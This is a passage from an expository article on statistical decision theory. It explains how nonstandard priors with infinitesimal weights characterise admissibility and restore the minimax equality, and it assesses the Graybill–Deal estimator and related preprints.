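Infinitesimal weights can be necessary even with two parameters. Suppose that for each x from 0 to 1 there is a procedure with risk x at θ₁ and (1 − x)² at θ₂, and the statistician may also use mixtures of these procedures. The procedure with x = 1 has risks (1, 0) and is admissible, because every other procedure has a positive risk at θ₂.

Let the prior put weight p on θ₁ and 1 − p on θ₂. Changing x from 1 to 1 − h changes the Bayes risk by

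−ph + (1 − p)h².

If p is a positive real number, this change is negative for every positive h smaller than both p/(1 − p) and 1, so no prior with positive real weights selects (1, 0). The prior with p = 0 does select it, but gives θ₁ no weight.

Now let p be a positive infinitesimal. For every positive real h, the term (1 − p)h² is larger than ph, so every ordinary rival has a higher Bayes risk than (1, 0). The same holds for mixtures, because the averages of h and h² are then positive real numbers. The restriction to ordinary rivals is essential, because an internal rival with h = p/2 would have a slightly lower Bayes risk than (1, 0).

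This example does not contradict Blackwell and Girshick's theorem. The risk set's curved boundary has infinitely many corners and becomes horizontal at (1, 0). The only line that touches the set there without crossing it is horizontal, so its equation gives no weight to θ₁.

### Stein's and Blyth's conditions

Stein had given another condition for admissibility in 1955. It requires that for every parameter θ and every real ε > 0, some prior π with positive weight on θ satisfies

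excess Bayes risk of δ₀ under π ≤ ε · π({θ}).

This condition always implies admissibility, because a rival that was nowhere worse and was better by more than ε at θ would lower the average risk under π by more than ε · π({θ}). Stein proved the converse under technical assumptions, including a form of compactness for the procedures.

Theorem 4.7 of the preprint removes these assumptions by allowing nonstandard priors and comparing δ₀ only with ordinary rivals. The nonstandard Stein condition still permits a different prior for each θ and ε. The nonstandard Blyth condition requires one prior and one positive hyperreal number ρ such that the excess is infinitesimal relative to ρ, and ρ is at most some real multiple of the weight of each ordinary parameter. Each condition is equivalent to admissibility.

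The prior in the exact characterization is a hyperfinite list of positive weights, so it has a smallest weight, which can serve as a suitable ρ. The excess is zero, so its ratio to ρ is also zero.

Both conditions can use suitable sets of parameters instead of single parameters. Whenever one procedure has a lower risk than another at some parameter, its risk must be lower by at least a fixed positive amount throughout one of the sets. If the risk functions are continuous, small open sets are enough. Using sets makes the conditions usable with continuous priors, which give each single point probability zero.

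The preprint concludes that Blyth's method is complete, meaning it can establish the admissibility of every admissible procedure. This is true of the nonstandard version but not of the version with ordinary priors. The earlier number-guessing problem shows the difference if the loss for naming a number below θ is 2 instead of 1, while the loss for passing is still 1. Passing is then admissible, because any procedure that sometimes names a number has an expected loss above 1 when θ is large enough.

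Under an ordinary prior, however, the Bayes risk of an answer still approaches 0 as the answer grows, so passing has an excess of 1, which cannot be small relative to the probability of any set. A nonstandard prior can put weight 1/K² on each number below an infinite K and the remaining weight on K. Any ordinary procedure that names a number with positive probability then has a Bayes risk above 1, so passing is optimal among ordinary procedures.

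### The Graybill–Deal estimator

The preprint applies the new conditions to a problem that arises when two laboratories or two instruments measure the same quantity with different precision. The data are two samples of n observations from normal distributions with a common mean and unknown variances σ₁² and σ₂². Let x̄₁ and x̄₂ be the sample means and S₁² and S₂² the sample variances. In 1959, Franklin Graybill and R. B. Deal proposed weighting each mean by the reciprocal of its estimated variance, which for samples of equal size gives

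(S₂² x̄₁ + S₁² x̄₂)/(S₁² + S₂²).

According to *Alternative Estimation of the Common Mean of Two Normal Populations*, this estimator has a lower mean squared error than either sample mean when the samples have at least 11 observations, but there have been few attempts to settle whether it is admissible.

The preprint considers the estimators x̄₁ + (x̄₂ − x̄₁)φ, where the weight φ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the two sample variances. The Graybill–Deal weight is S₁²/(S₁² + S₂²). Bimal Kumar Sinha and Omar Mouqadem had asked in 1982 whether the estimator is admissible in this class. The risk of each member is

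σ₁²σ₂²/[n(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + [(σ₁² + σ₂²)/n] · E[(φ − σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²))²].

The first term is the same for every member, so the problem becomes one of estimating the ideal weight σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The preprint's nonstandard prior gives σ₁² and σ₂² independent inverse gamma distributions with a real shape α below 1/2 and an infinitesimal scale β. Under this prior, the relevant open sets of ordinary variances have probability at least a positive real multiple of β^(2α). The preprint bounds the excess Bayes risk of the Graybill–Deal estimator by a real multiple of β. If α = 1/4, the probabilities are at least of order √β and the excess is at most of order β. The ratio of the excess to these probabilities is infinitesimal, so the nonstandard Blyth condition would make the estimator admissible in the class.

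But the prior also gives every estimator in the class an infinite Bayes risk. The Bayes risk is finite only if α is above 1/2, and the comparison of rates requires α below 1/2. One infinite Bayes risk cannot be subtracted from another, so the proof can use only expected differences in loss. It computes these differences for given data and then exchanges the order of integration. The exchange may not be valid when the separate totals are infinite, and the preprint does not justify it. The calculation also requires at least three observations per sample, because with two the posterior means of the variances are infinite for α below 1/2. The proof is therefore incomplete as written. *Haosui Duanmu CV* (January 2025) does not list the preprint as published, in review or in preparation.

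Even a complete proof would not show whether an estimator outside the class dominates the Graybill–Deal estimator. Schrittesser said in 2022 that it was not known whether the Graybill–Deal estimator is admissible among all estimators. One wider class, which contains the maximum likelihood estimator, also lets φ depend on the squared difference between the sample means. Sinha and Mouqadem proved that the Graybill–Deal estimator is extended admissible in this class when the sample sizes are equal and at least five.

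Simulations give some reason to doubt that the Graybill–Deal estimator is admissible there. 林, in *兩常態母群體共同平均數估計式 MLE 和 GDE 之比較*, a Tamkang University project report for 2007–08, compared it with the maximum likelihood estimator, using 100,000 repetitions per setting. When the two samples were the same size, with fewer than 25 observations each, maximum likelihood had the lower variance if σ₁² and σ₂² were very different, and Graybill–Deal did if they were similar. With equal samples of 25 or more, maximum likelihood appeared better regardless of the variances, although the difference was not statistically significant when they were similar. Maximum likelihood also appeared better regardless of the variances when one sample was more than about five times as large as the other. These results cannot establish domination at every parameter value, and they do not conflict with Graybill–Deal's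 admissibility in the smaller class, which excludes the maximum likelihood estimator.

### Can infinitesimal weights be degrees of belief?

In the exact characterization, every ordinary parameter has positive weight, even when there are uncountably many. Philosophers call this property regularity. Some hold that rational degrees of belief should have it, because assigning probability zero to something possible seems to treat it as impossible. Others doubt that infinitesimals can achieve regularity.

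Timothy Williamson (2007), in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?*, considers a fair coin tossed infinitely many times. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss after the first does. But the tosses after the first also form an infinite sequence of fair tosses, so the two probabilities should be equal. The only number equal to half of itself is zero, so the probability of all heads cannot be a positive infinitesimal.

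Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, deny that the two events must have equal probabilities. In a model with an infinite number N of tosses, the probability that all N land heads is 2^(−N), while the probability that the last N − 1 land heads is 2^(−(N−1)), which is twice as large. Relabeling the tosses therefore doesn't preserve probability exactly in this model. Williamson's argument thus counts against combining regularity with this symmetry, but the characterization of admissibility does not assume the symmetry.

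Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that infinitesimals are unnecessary for distinguishing the improbable from the impossible. A real-valued probability function includes a collection of events, in which an event with probability zero can differ from the empty event. Easwaran also argues that there are more distinctions among hyperreal numbers than a person's beliefs can contain.

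In *Underdetermination of Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2021), Alexander Pruss uses a theorem to make a related objection. Given a probability function with infinitesimal values, one can split each value into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, then double every remainder. The new function still adds up correctly and ranks all events in the same order, so there seems to be no reason to prefer one function to the other.

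Emanuele Bottazzi and Mikhail Katz reply to Pruss in *Internality, Transfer, and Infinitesimal Modeling of Infinite Processes* (2021). They point out that the altered functions are not internal, so transfer does not apply to them. In a hyperfinite lottery with N equally likely tickets, an internal probability function must give each ticket exactly 1/N. The reply is relevant to Duanmu and Roy's priors, which are internal by definition, but it does not make those priors unique. In the two-parameter example, every positive infinitesimal p gives the same ranking of the ordinary procedures, by risk at θ₂ with ties broken by risk at θ₁, so a person's choices among them cannot show whether p is ε or 2ε.

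Nonstandard priors obey the usual rules of probability within the enlarged universe, and Duanmu and Roy do not present them as a weakened kind of prior. They describe these priors as expressing extreme uncertainty that no ordinary prior can express. In the theorem itself, they claim only that a suitable prior exists, whether or not anyone could hold it as a belief.

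## Does the minimax equality hold in every decision problem?

Statistical decision theory treats worst-case performance as a game. Nature picks a prior π to make the Bayes risk high, and the statistician picks a procedure δ to make it low. If the statistician commits first, nature can answer with the worst parameter for δ, so the statistician can hold the risk down only to the *upper value*, or minimax value:

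inf_δ sup_θ r(θ, δ).

Here inf is the greatest lower bound and sup the least upper bound, since a best choice may not exist. If nature commits first, the statistician can answer with a procedure suited to π. Nature can then guarantee only the *lower value*:

sup_π inf_δ r(π, δ).

The lower value never exceeds the upper value. The *minimax equality* holds when the two are equal. A prior that attains the lower value is called *least favorable*.

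In the earlier table of four procedures, the upper and lower values are both 1, because B never has a risk above 1 and no procedure has a Bayes risk below 1 when p = 1/2. The equality holds in every problem with finitely many parameters if the statistician may randomize, but it can fail without randomization. If only A, C and D are available, for example, the upper value is 3 and the lower value is 2.

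The minimax equality holds in the normal mean problem, where both sides equal 1. But no ordinary prior is least favorable, because the estimate x would be Bayes under such a prior, and x is not Bayes under any ordinary prior.

### The smaller fraction wins

With infinitely many parameters, the equality itself can fail. Duanmu and colleagues take an example from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook. Nature and the statistician each name a fraction 1/n, where n is a natural number, and there are no data. The statistician's loss is 1 if nature's fraction is smaller, −1 if the statistician's is smaller, and 0 if they are equal. (Adding 1 to every loss would make them all nonnegative and raise both values by 1.)

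Suppose the statistician commits first, perhaps to a randomized procedure. For any ε > 0, the procedure picks from some finite set of fractions with probability above 1 − ε. Nature can name a fraction smaller than all of them, which makes the risk greater than 1 − 2ε. Every procedure therefore has a worst-case risk of 1, so the upper value is 1. If nature commits first, then by the same argument, the statistician can bring the Bayes risk below −1 + 2ε, so the lower value is −1.

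The gap can even be infinite. Suppose nature chooses a real number θ, the statistician chooses a real number a, and the loss is |θ − a| if this distance is rational and 0 otherwise. The statistician may randomize over at most countably many numbers. Any such procedure chooses some number a₀ with positive probability, and nature can choose a θ that differs from a₀ by an arbitrarily large whole number, so the upper value is infinite. But the real numbers fall into uncountably many classes, with two numbers in the same class exactly when their difference is rational, and any ordinary prior gives at least one class probability zero. The statistician can choose a member of that class and have a Bayes risk of 0, so the lower value is 0.

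### Nonstandard priors for nature

Theorem 3.5 of Duanmu and colleagues restores the equality by allowing nature to use nonstandard priors. For any convex class C of procedures,

inf_δ sup_θ r(θ, δ) = max_Π inf_δ st(\*r(Π, \*δ)),

where δ ranges over C on both sides and Π over all nonstandard priors. The symbol st denotes the standard part, with ∞ as the standard part of a positive infinite number. The maximum means that some nonstandard prior attains the value, so a least favorable one always exists.

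For one half of the proof, transfer shows that the risk of \*δ at any point of \*Θ is at most the ordinary worst-case risk of δ, so the same bound holds for its average under Π. The lower value therefore cannot exceed the upper value, even when nonstandard priors are allowed.

To find a prior that reaches the upper value, we fix a real number v below it and choose finitely many procedures from C. Every mixture of these procedures has a risk above v at some parameter, since otherwise the upper value would be at most v. The compactness argument from the characterization of admissibility then gives a finite set of parameters such that every mixture has a risk above v at one of these parameters.

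On this finite set, the risk vectors of the mixtures form a convex set that contains no vector whose coordinates are all at most v. As in the two-parameter problem, a separating hyperplane gives a prior under which every mixture has a Bayes risk of at least v.

We want a nonstandard prior Π such that \*r(Π, \*δ) ≥ v for every δ in C and every real v below the upper value. Any finite set of these conditions involves finitely many procedures and a largest v, so a prior of the kind just described satisfies them. By saturation, a single nonstandard prior satisfies all the conditions.

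The theorem allows infinite risks, but the separating step needs a small repair when they occur. The preprint replaces each infinite risk with v + 1, so the resulting set of risk vectors may not be convex. One can instead replace the infinite risks of the chosen procedures with a large enough finite number before forming the mixtures. MaRDI portal's *Haosui Duanmu*, a publication list marked as incomplete, gives no journal for the preprint.

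In the fraction game, nature can put all its probability on 1/K for an infinite K. This number is smaller than every ordinary fraction. For any real ε > 0, an ordinary randomized procedure has probability above 1 − ε of naming a fraction from some finite set. Its Bayes risk is therefore infinitely close to 1, so nature achieves the upper value.

The equality depends on letting nature use every nonstandard prior while limiting the statistician to ordinary procedures. If the statistician could also use internal procedures, naming 1/(K + 1) would beat the prior on 1/K, and no other nonstandard prior would help nature. In the ordinary game, under every prior, the statistician can bring the Bayes risk arbitrarily close to −1. By transfer, the same is true of internal priors and internal procedures, so the lower value is again −1, while the upper value remains 1. Allowing internal procedures but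 only ordinary priors would reverse the outcome, since the answer 1/K has risk −1 at every ordinary fraction.

The theorem therefore expresses the ordinary upper value in terms of nonstandard priors, but does not give the fully enlarged game a single value. This expression is useful when ordinary priors can be derived from the nonstandard ones.

When the upper value V is finite, every minimax procedure is nonstandard Bayes under any least favorable nonstandard prior. Its Bayes risk is at most V, because V is its worst-case risk, and no ordinary procedure has a Bayes risk more than infinitesimally below V. Theorem 5.18 already showed that each minimax procedure is nonstandard Bayes under some prior if all risks are finite. The new result gives a single prior that works for every minimax procedure, and it allows other procedures to have infinite risk.

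### Compact parameter spaces

The most direct ordinary consequence is for compact parameter spaces. If the upper value is finite and every risk function is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the risk at a point may jump above the risks nearby but not below them, then the minimax equality holds with ordinary priors and a least favorable prior exists. Every minimax procedure is Bayes under that prior. Duanmu and colleagues describe the theorem as a slight generalization of one that Maurice Sion published in 1958.

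The proof moves the probability of a nonstandard prior from its points to their standard parts, which gives a standard prior called the push-down. If the risk is upper semicontinuous, the risk at a standard part is at least as high as the risk at the original point, up to an infinitesimal. The push-down is therefore at least as unfavorable to the statistician as the nonstandard prior.

The fraction game has continuous risk functions, because its fractions are isolated points, but its parameter space is not compact. If nature may also name 0 but the statistician may not, the space becomes compact and the prior on 1/K pushes down to 0. Nature then always wins by naming 0, so both values are 1. If the statistician may name 0 too, both values are 0. The answer 0 then has risk −1 at each positive fraction and risk 0 at θ = 0, so its risk function has an upward jump of the permitted kind.

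### Finitely additive priors

If the parameter space is not compact, a point such as 1/K may have no standard part in it. A nonstandard prior Π still defines a prior on the ordinary parameters, which assigns each set A the standard part of Π(\*A). This new prior is finitely additive but may not be countably additive. For example, the prior concentrated on 1/K produces one that gives probability 0 to each single fraction and, for every n, probability 1 to the set of all fractions below 1/n.

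The rounding changes the average of any bounded function f by at most an infinitesimal. For every real ε > 0, some function with finitely many values is within ε of f everywhere. The average of that function is a finite sum of values times probabilities, so rounding the probabilities changes it only infinitesimally. Since ε can be any positive real number, the average of f also changes by at most an infinitesimal.

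If every procedure has a bounded risk function, the nonstandard theorem therefore implies that the minimax equality holds with finitely additive priors and that one of these priors is least favorable. David Heath and William Sudderth had proved this by a different method in 1972. In the fraction game, the finitely additive prior just described gives nature the value 1 against every ordinary procedure.

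In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (1978), Heath and Sudderth proved that if the loss is bounded, a procedure is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a finitely additive prior. Duanmu and Roy derive this result by rounding the prior from Theorem 5.18. They assume only that each procedure has a bounded risk function, although they note that the original proof also works under this assumption.

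For some problems, ordinary priors can replace a finitely additive one. Suppose Θ is a totally bounded metric space, meaning that for every ε > 0 it can be divided into finitely many pieces of diameter at most ε. Suppose also that, for a single number k, every procedure's risk differs between any two parameters by at most k times the distance between them. Duanmu and colleagues prove that the minimax equality then holds with ordinary priors, and that nature can get as close to the upper value as desired using priors on finitely many points.

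One can prove this directly by starting with a least favorable finitely additive prior and moving the probability of each piece to one point inside that piece. Moving it changes every procedure's Bayes risk by at most kε, so the new prior's lowest Bayes risk is within kε of the upper value.

The theorem needs both assumptions. In the fraction game the parameter space is totally bounded, but no single k works for all n, because the loss can change by 1 between 1/n and 1/(n + 1), which are less than 1/n² apart. To see that total boundedness is also needed, let each side name a natural number, and let the loss be θ − a, cut off at 1 and −1. The risks then satisfy the condition with k = 1, but the natural numbers are not totally bounded, and the upper and lower values are again 1 and −1.

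### Finitely additive randomization

In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (2019), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues also let the statistician randomize with finitely additive probabilities. They assume only that the loss is bounded below and allow it to be infinite. Every problem then has a minimax procedure and a least favorable prior, and every minimax procedure is Bayes under that prior. The admissible procedures are all Bayes, and they form a complete class.

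The extra randomizations fill gaps in the set of possible risks. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives probabilities p for an event and 1 − p for its complement. Each of the two probabilities incurs squared error, plus a penalty of 0.5 if it is on the wrong side of 1/2. As p falls toward 1/2, the total loss approaches 0.5 if the event happens and 1.5 if it does not. At p = 1/2, however, the loss is 1 in both cases, so no single choice of p attains the pair (0.5, 1.5). A finitely additive distribution that gives probability 1 to every interval (1/2, 1/2 + ε) does attain it.

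In the fraction game, a statistician who is allowed to randomize with finitely additive distributions can choose one that gives probability 1 to the fractions below 1/n, for every n. For each fixed θ, the statistician then names a smaller fraction with probability 1, so the risk is −1 at every parameter. Both values are therefore −1, whereas they were 1 when only nature could use a merely finitely additive distribution.

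If both sides use such distributions, the expected loss is −1 when averaged over the statistician's fraction first and 1 when averaged over nature's first. Schervish and colleagues average over the data, then over the statistician's randomization, and finally over the prior. They chose this order to stay close to the classical definitions of risk and Bayes risk, but in this game it guarantees that the statistician wins. Their general equality therefore concerns a different game from the one in Heath and Sudderth's 1972 theorem.

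Even with the additional randomizations, some priors have no Bayes procedure. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the statistician names an open interval. The loss is 0.1 times the length left uncovered, plus the reciprocal of the interval's length if the interval contains θ. Under a finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to every interval (0, b), naming (1/n, 1) has a Bayes risk of 0.1/n. This risk approaches 0 as n grows, but Schervish and colleagues prove that no procedure has a Bayes risk of exactly 0.

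### Unbounded risks

A finitely additive probability determines the average of every bounded function, but not always of an unbounded one. The usual rule is to cut the function off at a height m, average the result, and let m grow. Schervish and colleagues also allow other rules, so a prior in their sense includes a rule for averaging unbounded functions.

The choice affects which procedures are Bayes. Let θ be 0, 1, 2, …, with no data, and let the actions have the following losses:

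| Action | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss at θ ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0 | θ |
| Option n, for n = 1, 2, … | 1 + 1/n | 0 |

Staying is extended admissible because any mixture that includes gambling has unbounded risk, and any other mixture has a risk of at least 1 at θ = 0. But staying is not Bayes under any finitely additive prior with the usual average. If the prior gives probability q to θ = 0, option n has a Bayes risk of q(1 + 1/n). For staying to be optimal, that risk must be at least 1 for every n, which requires q = 1, but then gambling has a Bayes risk of 0.

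A nonstandard prior can put probability 1/K on an infinite K and the rest on 0. Gambling then has a Bayes risk of exactly 1, the same as staying, and every ordinary option n has a Bayes risk above 1. Rounding the probabilities discards the weight 1/K, which matters because the loss there is K. Rounding the Bayes risks instead preserves the comparison and defines a prior in the wider sense of Schervish and colleagues.

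More generally, they prove that if a procedure with bounded risk is not Bayes under any prior in this wider sense, some other procedure has lower risk by a fixed amount at every parameter value. That other procedure may use finitely additive randomization.

In 2021, Duanmu and Roy listed the relationship between extended admissible and finitely additive Bayes procedures as an open problem. The example shows that the two classes can differ under the usual average, but neither it nor the two later preprints give a general criterion for when they coincide. The preprints treat finitely additive priors only for bounded risks.

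### Admissibility and finitely additive priors

Duanmu and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2021 preprint that, for bounded risks, a procedure is admissible if and only if it is Bayes under a finitely additive prior. This claim is too strong even with two parameters, since the earlier procedure with risks (0, 5) is Bayes but inadmissible.

Theorem 5.5, which they cite for the claim, is a different result. It concerns a version of Stein's condition that uses finitely additive priors instead of ordinary ones. The condition limits the excess Bayes risk to ε times the prior's weight on θ. By the theorem, it is equivalent to admissibility if the risks are bounded and the set of procedures is compact in a topology that makes the risk at each parameter continuous in the procedure.

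Compactness allows the proof to round a nonstandard prior. Rounding alone would turn an infinitesimal weight on θ into zero, but compactness yields a prior whose weight on θ is at least some positive real number. That number may depend on ε, as in the earlier problem with risks x and (1 − x)². There, the procedure with risks (1, 0) has an excess Bayes risk of p²/(4(1 − p)) when θ₁ has a small weight p. The excess is below εp if p is small enough, so ordinary priors satisfy Stein's condition, although no single prior with positive real weights makes the procedure Bayes.
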